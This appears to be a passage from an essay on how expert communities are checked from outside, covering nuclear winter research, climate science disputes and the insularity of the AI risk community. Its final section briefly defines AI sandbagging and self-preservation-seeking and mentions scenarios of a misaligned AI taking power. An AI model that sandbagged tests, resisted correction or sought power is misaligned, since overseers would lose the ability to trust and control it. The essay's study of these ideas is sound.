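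This is a good argument for investigating the danger, but weaker evidence that the estimate was too low. People remember the dangers that scientists missed more readily than feared dangers that never happened. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) mentions one that never happened. During the wartime project to build the first atomic bomb, Teller worried that the heat of an explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and set off a chain reaction around the planet.

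In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Department of Defense took the possibility of climatic effects seriously but drew the opposite conclusion from Sagan's. It argued that these effects made preventing nuclear war even more important, and that America therefore had to maintain its deterrent. People could evidently accept much of the science without accepting Sagan's policy.

### A weapons laboratory repeats the calculation

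Livermore's scientists had finished their own study by August 1983, more than two months before the Parade article. The laboratory had an interest in a reassuring answer, since its work depended on government spending on nuclear weapons. Michael MacCracken, one of the study's leaders, had been Teller's doctoral student. Yet Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983), in *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, concluded that a 5,300-megaton war could cool continental areas by up to 30°C. They described their results as in "qualitative accord" with those of Turco's group.

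They also found reasons to expect a milder effect. Their reference case had 208 million tonnes of smoke, and their two-dimensional climate model showed northern land cooling by 5–10°C on average, with much larger drops possible far from the sea. They thought firestorms, intense city fires that could carry smoke into the upper atmosphere, were unlikely, a question scientists still debate.

Tarter and colleagues explained how an early version of the TTAPS study had estimated the smoke from cities in a war of 10,000 megatons. It assumed that fires would cover 680,000 square kilometres containing 30,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre. Half the fuel would burn, 5 per cent of what burned would become smoke, and a quarter of the smoke would wash out near the fires. Multiplying these assumptions gives

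680,000 × 30,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.75 ≈ 380 million tonnes,

which is close to the draft's figure of about 350 million. But the Livermore scientists thought that cities might contain only half as much fuel, and that the share turning into smoke might be as little as a tenth of the assumed value. With both changes, the total falls to about 19 million tonnes. Other changes, such as more of the fuel burning, would raise it. They concluded that the total amount of smoke could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

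An error of that size could change whether a nuclear winter is predicted. *Global Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War*, a later review of Livermore's research, estimates that less than about 50 million tonnes of smoke would probably cool only some regions, while more than about 300 million tonnes would probably bring darkness and cold to much of both hemispheres. Between these amounts, the outcome depends heavily on details such as the height of the smoke and the time of year.

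Livermore's partial agreement was valuable evidence because few people would have expected it from a weapons laboratory. But the public did not hear about it at first, because the report was marked internal and not for outside distribution. According to Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), which reprints a commentary by the National Security Archive, when the Department of Energy released the report decades later, it at first withheld the names of those who had worked on it.

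The laboratory's interests were independent of the TTAPS group's, but its assumptions were much less so. It started with a similar war and adjusted the TTAPS smoke estimates. By the end of 1983, Sagan could cite half a dozen calculations that confirmed the result, including some by Soviet scientists, whom he thanked for "independent confirmations". The Livermore review calls the agreement among the newer climate models "somewhat deceptive", partly because they had all started with the same assumptions about smoke. The Department of Defense complained that the Soviets had merely returned America's own technical analysis.

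A mistake about smoke would have affected all these calculations in the same direction. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, for example, six of them would count as only 1.5 independent ones under the formula for the effective number of experts. The calculations did test the climate model, since several groups replaced the single column of air with models of the whole globe. In these global models, the average cooling over land was well below the 1983 maximum, though the centres of the continents still cooled by similar amounts.

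### Committees that included the authors

The US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, announced the results of its own review in December 1984 and published the review in 1985. For its baseline case, a 6,500-megaton war that produced 180 million tonnes of smoke, it predicted cooling of 10–20°C. The smoke ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes across its scenarios, so the outcome could be anything from regional cooling to darkness over much of the world.

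| Study | Size of war | Smoke | Cooling over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 million tonnes | About 35°C in continental interiors |
| Tarter and colleagues, 1983 | 5,300 megatons | 208 million tonnes | 5–10°C on average, up to 30°C inland |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 million tonnes | 10–20°C |

The temperatures are not strictly comparable, since some are averages and others are extremes. Still, the later studies found less smoke and generally less cooling, even though they assumed slightly larger wars.

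Turco and Toon both sat on the committee that wrote the 1985 report. An international study by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) had a similar overlap. Its volume on the atmosphere had six authors, who included Turco, Ackerman and Crutzen, but also Livermore's MacCracken. SCOPE considered a war of about 6,000 megatons, and the National Academies describe its temperature estimates as similar to those of the 1985 report.

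The American committee and the international study both had good reason to include people who had worked on the 1983 paper, since few others had studied the subject. They could explain their assumptions, and sceptical colleagues could question them face to face. But neither study fully qualifies as external validation, meaning a check by people who do not depend on the claim for money, position or standing. Turco contributed to the 1983 paper and to both later studies, so a minister who treated them as three separate verdicts would be counting his three times.

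### The estimates shrink, and a forecast fails

People outside the original group soon argued for a milder effect. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in Foreign Affairs. Their three-dimensional climate model, which accounted for heat stored in the oceans, predicted temperatures more like autumn than winter. They considered the original apocalyptic conclusions very improbable, though they still expected serious damage to farming. Neither had co-written the 1983 paper, so their work was a more independent check of its climate calculation, but it did much less to test the smoke estimates.

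Other researchers re-examined how much the fires would burn. Small and Bush estimated in 1985 that attacks on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier studies had assumed, although critics questioned some of the assumptions behind this estimate. The TTAPS group had assumed that an average amount of forest surrounded every military target, but most American missile silos stand among fields or prairie. A newspaper column reproduced by Science Musings (1986) describes a review by Joyce Penner, another leader of Livermore's 1983 study. Penner pointed out that earlier studies had counted some ground twice, because nearby explosions would burn some of the same area, and that targets such as airports are often at the edge of a city, where there is less to burn. Penner still thought the worst case was possible.

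Iraqi forces created an unplanned test of the claim in 1991, when they set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait during the Gulf War. Sagan had warned that smoke from such fires could rise high enough to disrupt harvests across southern Asia. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the ground around the Persian Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and Asia's harvests were not disrupted. Sagan later acknowledged the mistake.

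The failed forecast damaged the forecasters' credibility more than it damaged the theory. Separate oil wells burning for months do not concentrate their heat as a whole city burning at once might, so the fires did not closely resemble a firestorm. But the forecast was wrong about how high smoke rises, which also matters for nuclear winter, and Livermore researchers had been more cautious on this point since 1983. Anyone who had believed the forecast because of the group's authority had good reason to put less trust in its other estimates of how high smoke rises.

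By then few people were paying attention. Scouras and colleagues attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to unresolved scientific uncertainties, a lack of practical policies and the mixing of science with politics. If they are right, the publicity around the warning may have made governments less willing to keep studying nuclear winter.

### Smaller wars and a larger disagreement

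Research revived in 2007, when a group centred on Rutgers University and the University of Colorado studied a war between countries such as India and Pakistan. Toon and colleagues assumed that each side exploded 50 weapons over cities, and that each weapon was about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and burned 13 square kilometres. They estimated the fuel in the burned areas at about 11 tonnes per resident. They calculated that the fires would produce between 0.85 and 5.22 million tonnes of soot, depending on the country attacked.

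Alan Robock and colleagues then used a modern climate model to simulate the effects of 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper part of the lower atmosphere. The Earth's average temperature fell by up to 1.25°C, with cooling lasting roughly ten years, and rainfall declined by about 10 per cent. The temperature drop is far smaller than the 1983 estimate, but it is a global average that includes the oceans, and it comes from a war with a total yield of only 1.5 megatons.

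The same six people wrote both papers. Two of them, Toon and Turco, had also helped write the 1983 study, and a third, Georgiy Stenchikov, had worked on one of the first Soviet calculations. The second paper took its soot estimate from the first, so it could not reveal a mistake in that estimate. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, later funded Robock and Toon, which led to many studies of the effects on oceans, fisheries, food and the economy. Those studies examined what the soot would do if it reached the upper atmosphere, but did not settle whether it would.

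In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated how fires from a similar war would spread and how their smoke would rise, using fuel data from the suburbs of an American city. Most of the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. Only 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes rose higher, about a twentieth of what Robock's group had used, and the effect on climate was too small to distinguish from normal variation.

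The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere. Temperatures fell by as much as 2°C, at least as much as in Robock's simulation. The two groups therefore largely agree about the effects of soot that reaches the stratosphere, but disagree about whether the fires could lift it there.

In a 2019 reply, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the simulated suburb contained too little fuel to represent the dense cities of South Asia, where a hotter fire could carry its smoke much higher. The objection is reasonable, but their own fuel estimate is also uncertain because they infer what would burn from population. To settle the matter, researchers would need to survey what buildings in such cities contain and measure how it burns, not just run more climate simulations.

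Ross argues that institutional interests explain much of the disagreement. University scientists usually predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually question it. Severe cooling would weaken the case for a nuclear first strike because the attacker would suffer as well. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not collaborate with the university researchers, whom Reisner has called "the nuclear winter community", so each side could see the other as insular.

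The pattern has important exceptions. Livermore broadly confirmed the effect in 1983, even though this went against its interests. Swedish, Swiss and new Livermore studies followed the work of 2007, and Scouras and colleagues report that most of the newer research predicted global effects, while Los Alamos found negligible ones. Ross makes the good point, in reply to those who consider the lower estimates more objective, that preferring a moderate answer whatever the evidence is also a bias.

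### The National Academies' review of 2025

Congress asked for a new review in a defence law for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The National Academies disclose that the National Nuclear Security Administration paid for the study. That agency oversees the American weapons laboratories, and its own scientists were involved in the dispute. But the committee included people connected to both sides. Katherine Lundquist came from Livermore and had worked on the laboratory's recent study, while Nicole Lovenduski, of the University of Colorado, had published with Toon and Robock. The committee also heard from Toon, Robock and Reisner.

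The members did no modelling of their own and did not consider radioactive fallout. They described four wars for future researchers to study, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. They considered many of the older scenarios too large for today's arsenals. They thought a country was more likely to use about half its weapons than all of them, and advised researchers to base the fraction used in each scenario on credible estimates from military experts. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

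The National Academies concluded that researchers can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about how wars, fires, ecosystems and societies would behave. The Academies place the greatest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, because researchers lack good data on what cities contain, how rubble burns and how much soot it releases, and in the effects on food, health and society, which depend on how people respond. Uncertainty also accumulates, so an estimate of famine is less certain than the estimate of cooling it is based on.

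Outside checks have not refuted the basic mechanism. Even Los Alamos's model shows global cooling if enough soot reaches the stratosphere. But they have greatly weakened the confident predictions of 1983, especially the claim that a 100-megaton war would be almost as bad as one fifty times larger. Four decades of work have narrowed the disagreement about the climate much more than the disagreement about fires and smoke, which Tarter and colleagues identified in 1983 as a main source of uncertainty.

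The committee avoided ruling on which side had the better fire estimates. That probably helped its members agree, but it leaves a minister without a verdict on the question that matters most. The committee recommended a series of model comparisons, in which separate groups run their models with the same inputs, as climate scientists have long done. If one group's fires loft far more soot than another's from the same city and weather, the difference must come from the models. The range of plausible results from each comparison would feed into the next, so climate modellers could test several amounts of soot without first agreeing on one.

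In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a separate scientific panel on the physical and social effects of nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale. Ross reports that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and that the United States abstained. The panel's report is due in 2027 and will be the UN's first on the subject since 1988. The panel's sponsors depend less on the American weapons laboratories than the 2025 committee did, but many of the non-nuclear states that want nuclear weapons abolished have cited the climate danger as a reason, so they too have an interest in the answer. The panel will be more convincing if it includes specialists in urban fires who have never taken a side on nuclear winter.

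## How did climate science answer the charge that it was a closed circle?

Climate science is a much larger field than nuclear winter research, and scientists can check some of its claims against thermometer readings. But a few dozen people may do most of the work on a particular question, and critics have accused them of forming a closed circle. The most explicit accusation concerned the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1998 and extended to the past thousand years in 1999. Reliable thermometer records go back only about 150 years, so the three scientists estimated earlier temperatures from proxies, natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. Their graph sloped gently downwards for nine centuries and then rose steeply in the twentieth.

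The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, featured the graph prominently in its 2001 report. Two Canadians, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, then found fault with the graph's statistics, and the staff of a US House of Representatives committee asked the statistician Edward Wegman to assess their criticisms. *Ad Hoc Committee Report on the 'Hockey Stick' Global Climate Reconstruction* (2006), by Wegman, Scott and Said, found the criticisms valid and argued that Mann's field was too close-knit for its members to check one another properly.

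### The statistical complaint

Mann's group had used principal component analysis, a method that condenses many data series into a few patterns, starting with the one that accounts for the most variation. Analysts normally begin by subtracting each series' average over the whole period, but Mann's group subtracted the average for 1902–1980.

Suppose a tree-ring series stays at 0 from 1400 to 1901 and at 1 from 1902 to 1980. Its variance is about 0.12 when measured around its average for all 581 years. When measured around its twentieth-century average, the variance appears to be 0.86, about seven times as large, because 502 of the 581 values are a full unit away from that average. A series with the same average in both periods would show no such increase, so the method favours any series whose average changes in the twentieth century.

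Wegman and colleagues confirmed this by repeating McIntyre and McKitrick's tests, in which the method produced hockey sticks from random noise. They also mixed 69 series of pure noise with one that had a warm Middle Ages and a later cold spell, and shifted that series away from its true average. The method picked out that series, so it could also exaggerate shapes other than hockey sticks if they were present in the data and wrongly centred.

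The National Research Council reviewed the same work, also at the request of Congress, in *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006). It agreed that the method tends to bias the shape of the results and did not recommend it. But other researchers had obtained similar averages for the hemisphere without it, so the mistake had made little difference. The Council was more concerned that the part of the graph before the sixteenth century depended heavily on data from one region of the western United States. It also found that scientists had underestimated the uncertainty of published reconstructions in general.

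| Claim | The Council's verdict |
|---|---|
| The last decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years | High confidence |
| They were warmer than any comparable period in the previous 1,000 years, at least in the Northern Hemisphere | Plausible |
| The 1990s were probably the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, in at least 1,000 years | Even less confidence |
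| Any statement about average temperatures before about the year 900 | Very little confidence |

The two reviews conflict less than they may seem to. Wegman's group asked whether the method was sound, while the National Research Council also asked whether the conclusion held without it. The Council added that such reconstructions of past temperatures are not the primary evidence that people are warming the planet. A government that had based its climate policy on the hockey stick alone would have had reason to reconsider, but few governments had.

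### The map of co-authors

To study the field's social structure, Wegman's group first mapped Mann and 42 co-authors and reported that Mann was connected to all of them. In *Adventures in social network analysis*, the economist John Quiggin (2011) pointed out that this result was guaranteed because the group had built the network by looking up Mann's co-authors.

A second map avoided the problem by covering the 75 most frequently published authors in the field. Mann was still well connected, but so were several others. Some groups had no direct link to Mann, and one group had no links to anyone else on the map. Wegman's group did not map another field for comparison, so readers could not tell whether this field was unusually close-knit. Wegman's group also had no records of who had refereed whose papers, and inferred from the co-authorships that referees were likely to be sympathetic.

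The best evidence that the reconstructions depended on one another came from their data. A comparison of twelve major reconstructions showed that many used the same proxies, so their similar results were unsurprising. The Research Council agreed that some reconstructions shared data and were not completely independent. If the errors of each pair had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the twelve together would count as fewer than two independent studies. A team led by Anders Moberg used sediments and other slow-changing records instead of tree rings for the long-term trend. It found larger natural swings than Mann had, with temperatures around the years 1000 to 1100 similar to those of the twentieth century before 1990. This more independent check supported Mann's claim about the most recent warmth but not the nearly straight handle of his hockey stick graph.

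Wegman's group also complained that climate scientists who relied heavily on statistics seemed to have little contact with statisticians. It recommended routinely involving statisticians, as regulators do in drug trials. The advice is good even if the map of co-authors proves little, because an experienced statistician might have noticed the centring mistake in 1998.

Wegman and three colleagues later turned the network analysis into a journal article, which conjectured that some styles of co-authorship could lead to "group-think" and less rigorous reviewing. Quiggin recounts that the journal's editor accepted the article within days and told them he had reviewed it personally. The journal retracted it in 2011 because its introduction contained uncredited text from Wikipedia and two textbooks, according to Scudellari's *Controversial climate study retracted*. Retraction Watch's *Climate science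 critic Wegman reprimanded by one university committee* reports that one committee at Wegman's university reprimanded him for plagiarism, while another found no misconduct. Quiggin's objection to the first map is a much stronger reason to doubt the analysis than the plagiarism, which does not show that the analysis was wrong.

### What the emails revealed

In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit in Copenhagen, someone released without permission about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. The unit's scientists had compiled one of the main records of global temperature and studied tree rings. Outsiders could read what members of a supposedly closed circle had written to one another.

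Some of the emails looked bad. Phil Jones, the unit's director, had asked why he should share data with someone whose aim was "to try and find something wrong with it". He told Mann that if two critics learned of Britain's new freedom of information law, he would "delete the file rather than send to anyone". When *Climate Research* published a paper that disputed the hockey stick, Jones wrote that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of the editor responsible. Keith Briffa, a colleague of Jones who edited another journal, asked a referee for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper.

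The university commissioned Muir Russell, a former civil servant, to lead a review of the scientists' conduct. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) concluded that the scientists' honesty and rigour were not in doubt, and found no subversion of peer review in the three cases they examined. Briffa already had a strongly negative report on the paper when he sent the email, and he later offered a chance to resubmit it. The publisher of *Climate Research* admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions before publishing the disputed paper, but none of the four referees had recommended rejection. Even if Jones was right about the paper's quality, a threat to boycott a journal could discourage other editors from publishing critics.

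The review was much harsher about openness. It found a consistent pattern of failing to share information, and evidence that scientists might have deleted emails to keep them from future requests. It also examined the notorious phrase "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring series, which stopped following thermometer readings in the late twentieth century and showed cooling while thermometers showed warming. For the cover of a 1999 report, the scientists had cut one tree-ring series off at 1960 and joined thermometer readings to the proxies. Russell and colleagues called the figure misleading because it explained neither step, though the unit discussed the tree-ring problem openly in other publications.

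They also observed that mainstream climate scientists had united against criticism, some of which attacked their personal integrity, and that this unity may have kept some of the unit's members from seeing any merit in the criticism. Turner and colleagues suspected similar defensiveness in their threatened groups of students. The critics' hostility may have made the scientists more insular.

The most convincing part of the review was a global temperature record that Russell's team produced without the unit's help. The team downloaded readings from public archives and wrote its own code in less than two days. Its record agreed closely with the unit's, whether it used raw or adjusted readings. The scientists had been wrong to hold back their list of weather stations, but they could not have been hiding an invented warming trend, because any competent researcher could have exposed it. The test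 could not detect faults in the thermometer readings themselves, such as extra warmth from growing cities, and Russell's team did not look for them.

A House of Commons committee held its own inquiry and found no case of dishonesty to answer. It concluded that Jones's refusal to share data was common practice in the field, but that the practice had to change. The UK Parliament's *Climate science 'must become more transparent'* (2010) sets out the committee's demand that climate scientists publish their raw data and computer code.

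Critics did not trust the inquiries. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, written for a group that campaigns against climate policies, called them hurried and insufficiently independent. One complaint was that the unit had been able to suggest which of its papers a second university panel, under Lord Oxburgh, should examine. Some of these objections had merit. Geoffrey Boulton, a member of Russell's team, had worked at the university until the 1980s. According to the UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011), the Commons committee itself thought that Russell should have taken evidence in public and had not fully investigated the deletion of emails, and that Oxburgh's panel should have been more open. These objections do not apply to the temperature calculation, because a reader who distrusted Russell could repeat it.

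### How the climate panel works

Critics feared that a small circle could use the IPCC to present its own views as those of the whole field. Mann had been a lead author of the chapter that featured the hockey stick. Wegman and colleagues recommended that the people who assess research for governments should not be the ones who produced it. This would prevent authors from judging their own work, but it could exclude those who understand it best. The nuclear winter committees had faced the same problem.

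The panel does no research of its own. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) describes how it produces a report:

1. The 194 member governments agree on the scope and elect a bureau to oversee the work.
2. Members of the bureau choose authors from people whom governments and other organisations have nominated.
3. The authors write a draft based on published research, and outside experts comment on it.
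4. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment on the new version. Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments.
5. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, though the scientists decide its content.

The IPCC's review process is much more open than the closed conference that reviewed nuclear winter. Drafts of its 2007 report received more than 90,000 comments, and Russell and colleagues found that the East Anglian scientists had worked in teams too large for them to dictate the text. Some people have proposed a similar panel for AI.

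The 2007 report wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, although some reviewers had questioned the passage. After the error came to light, the UN Secretary-General and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The Council appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist. The UN Environment Programme, one of the panel's two parent bodies, signed a $950,000 contract for the review and provided the initial money. The other parent body, the World Meteorological Organization, and seven governments also helped fund it. Shapiro's committee did not assess the science. It sought views from critics as well as supporters, and more than 400 people contributed.

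The committee considered the panel a success overall, but wanted more transparency, stronger management and clearer rules for describing uncertainty. It also wanted authors to show that they had considered a range of scientific views. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) lists including more alternative views among the committee's main recommendations. Over the next two years the panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and new guidance on uncertainty. It also created the executive committee that the InterAcademy Council had proposed, but without the three independent members Shapiro's committee had wanted.

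### A sceptic recalculates the warming

Richard Muller, the Berkeley physicist whose change of mind Bennington discusses, publicly endorsed the criticism of the hockey stick in 2004. He also doubted the thermometer records, because existing groups used only a fraction of the world's weather stations and adjusted some of the readings. Many stations stood near buildings or tarmac, and cities had grown up around others. In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to investigate these problems.

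Most of the team came from outside climate science. Its members included the physicist Saul Perlmutter, who won a Nobel Prize in 2011, and Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had criticised her colleagues' handling of dissent. The first phase cost about $620,000, of which $150,000 came from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had funded opponents of climate policy. Other money came from a government laboratory and a fund backed by Bill Gates, and the donors did not share a single view of global warming.

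Berkeley Earth used more than 36,000 stations, compared with 4,138 in the East Anglian record. When a station moved or changed its instruments, Berkeley Earth split its record and treated the pieces as separate stations, whereas other groups tried to correct the readings. It then combined the records statistically, giving less weight to unreliable ones and allowing for the distances between stations. Robert Rohde, Muller and colleagues estimated that the average temperature over land had risen by 0.90 ± 0.05°C between the 1950s and the 2000s, which was close to existing estimates. They also found that neither badly placed stations nor the growth of cities explained the warming.

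The check was valuable because its methods, staff and some of its funders differed from those of earlier groups, and because Muller had thought he might find serious errors. It was not fully independent, since it used many of the same thermometers. But the team also tested stations that other groups had not used and found similar warming.

In 2012 Muller went further and said that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming, but his evidence for this was weaker. His team had found that volcanic eruptions and rising carbon dioxide could together reproduce most of the temperature record since 1753, and that adding changes in the sun did not improve the fit. A good fit does not prove causation. Curry declined to be an author because she found the analysis oversimplified. Most climate scientists already accepted Muller's conclusion, but for stronger reasons, such as the physics of greenhouse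 gases and the cooling of the upper atmosphere while the surface warmed.

Muller's conversion impressed many people who had doubted the temperature record. Others had doubts about what was causing the warming or how much harm it would do, and better temperature data could not settle those questions. The team had also publicised its results before peer review, and its main paper appeared in the first issue of an obscure journal.

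Some critics went back on their word. Anthony Watts, a blogger whose volunteers had surveyed badly placed American stations, promised in March 2011 to accept whatever Berkeley Earth found. When the results came out that October, he rejected them, objecting that the team had analysed 60 years of data when his survey covered only 30. Other sceptics decided that Muller had never really been one of them. People who reclassify every convert in this way cannot learn anything from a sceptic's change of mind.

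### A bias towards caution

Wegman's group and other critics had feared that a closed community would exaggerate the danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists had more often understated it, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, and a researcher who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen may lose more standing than one who is too cautious.

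One of their examples was sea level, which satellites showed rising about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the panel's 2001 report had projected less than 2. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because its authors could not agree on how to estimate it. A group that publishes only what all its members accept tends to leave out the most frightening possibilities as well as the most speculative ones. Governments that must approve every line of a summary may add to this caution.

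Brysse and colleagues chose their examples, however, and one of the colleagues, Michael Oppenheimer, had long been an author for the panel. They acknowledged that some errors had overstated the danger, and the one about the Himalayan glaciers clearly did. Temperature forecasts show little bias either way. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten matched the warming that followed. The number rose to 14 after they allowed for mistakes about future emissions, which climate models do not try to predict. Some more recent models have simulated warming that is too fast, and the panel gave them less weight in its 2021 report.

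The evidence is therefore enough to reject the assumption that a close community must be alarmist. Pressure to agree pushes people towards whatever their group rewards. Climate scientists may have rewarded caution, but a community that recruits people because they fear a catastrophe could reward alarm.

### Five critics write a government report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, a former gas executive, commissioned a new outside check on climate science. He personally chose five authors, all known critics of mainstream views on climate change: Curry, McKitrick, the physicist Steven Koonin, and John Christy and Roy Spencer, who had worked together on satellite temperatures for decades. They wrote their report in about two months, without public meetings. Energy Department staff reviewed it, but the department published it on 29 July without outside peer review. The same day,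 the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to repeal the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for many American climate rules.

The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would do less economic harm than commonly believed and that aggressive cuts in emissions could be misguided. Many climate scientists agree with them that some models run too hot and that the highest emissions scenario is unlikely. But several scientists complained that the report misused their work. Hausfather pointed out that it used a single figure from the supplement to his study of past projections to cast doubt on climate models and ignored the study's finding that the models had done well.

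More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a reply to the report that ran to over 400 pages. They accused its five writers of selecting favourable evidence and misrepresenting the literature. The respondents were volunteers who already disagreed with the report, so their number adds little to their case. But readers can check their specific corrections against the papers cited.

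The National Academies funded and carried out a separate review. In September 2025 their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger. It called the evidence of current and future harm from greenhouse gases beyond scientific dispute. The Academies belong to the scientific establishment that Wright distrusted, but they drew committee members from several disciplines, invited public comment and sent the draft to outside reviewers.

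By Wegman's standards, Wright's group was more closed than the one around Mann. One official had chosen all five members because they were willing to challenge the consensus, so the public learned little from their agreement that it could not have predicted from who was chosen. They did not depend on the climate panel for their standing, but they were not independent of one another or of the official who wanted the report. Berkeley Earth had also begun with a sceptic, but it collected new data, and its leader was prepared to find that he was wrong.

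Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet openly and to have a fair balance of views. The Energy Department dissolved the group in September 2025 and argued that the law did not apply because its members had only exchanged facts and information with an official. Judge William Young rejected that argument and ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law. The ruling concerned how the department had formed and run the group, not whether its science was right. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed the 2009 finding on legal grounds, without relying on the five critics' report.

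## How closed is the community that warns about AI, and who pays for it?

The AI risk community built many of its own institutions, including forums, training programmes, grant-makers and research groups, whereas most climate scientists work in universities and publish in journals that existed long before anyone worried about global warming. Its members cluster around San Francisco Bay and in London, where they share offices, funders and sometimes homes. Many work for the companies whose products they warn about.

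### How the community formed

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no university post, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Many of today's prominent researchers say that his essays on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction brought them into the field. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which destroys everything people value to make more. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre on AI risk at Berkeley.

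For years most academics kept away from the community. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Celia Ford of Transformer that they had considered it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". This looks like Price's reputation trap, so outsiders caused some of the community's isolation. The work also moved away from universities because of its cost. By 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

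Ahmed and colleagues open their ethnography with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and eventually takes a job building language models. They argue that the community sustains itself by recruiting and advising people online, forecasting AI progress, doing safety research and running prize competitions. Each activity can filter people by belief, since a student who finds the danger implausible may stop after the first book.

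MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, saw applications rise about twentyfold in three years. By late 2025 its acceptance rate was almost as low as Harvard's. A programme this selective can choose people who already share its mentors' concerns. But many applicants may now come for the jobs, which would weaken the selection for shared concerns.

Much of the community's discussion takes place on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning well, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities had given for not publishing at machine-learning conferences.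 They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is the most worrying, because it keeps researchers inside an epistemic bubble.

People who warn about AI have a more reasonable complaint about the speed of peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Some overworked referees leave the reviewing to ChatGPT, and machine-learning researchers of every kind now post their papers online before review, so skipping peer review is less unusual in AI than it would be in medicine.

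The community also has a large vocabulary. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, and a system that sandbags deliberately does badly on a test. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Because that term contains a prediction, people who use it every day may come to treat the prediction as settled. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because only worried people bother to learn them.

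Personal ties are close as well. Ford writes that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a new research team, told Ford that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. But a friend of the existing staff is less likely than a stranger to bring an independent opinion.

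Still, members of the community disagree about a lot. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 experts from the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, at least to some degree, the standard story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes power from humans, and two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the slow collapse of human institutions. McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected. When asked about the community's mistakes, the experts often mentioned insularity and too little independent thought.

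McLean acknowledges that everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. An outsider therefore learns little from their shared belief in the danger, but a lot from their disagreement about how it would arise. If experts describe several incompatible routes to disaster after years of study, either there are many routes or nobody understands any of them very well.

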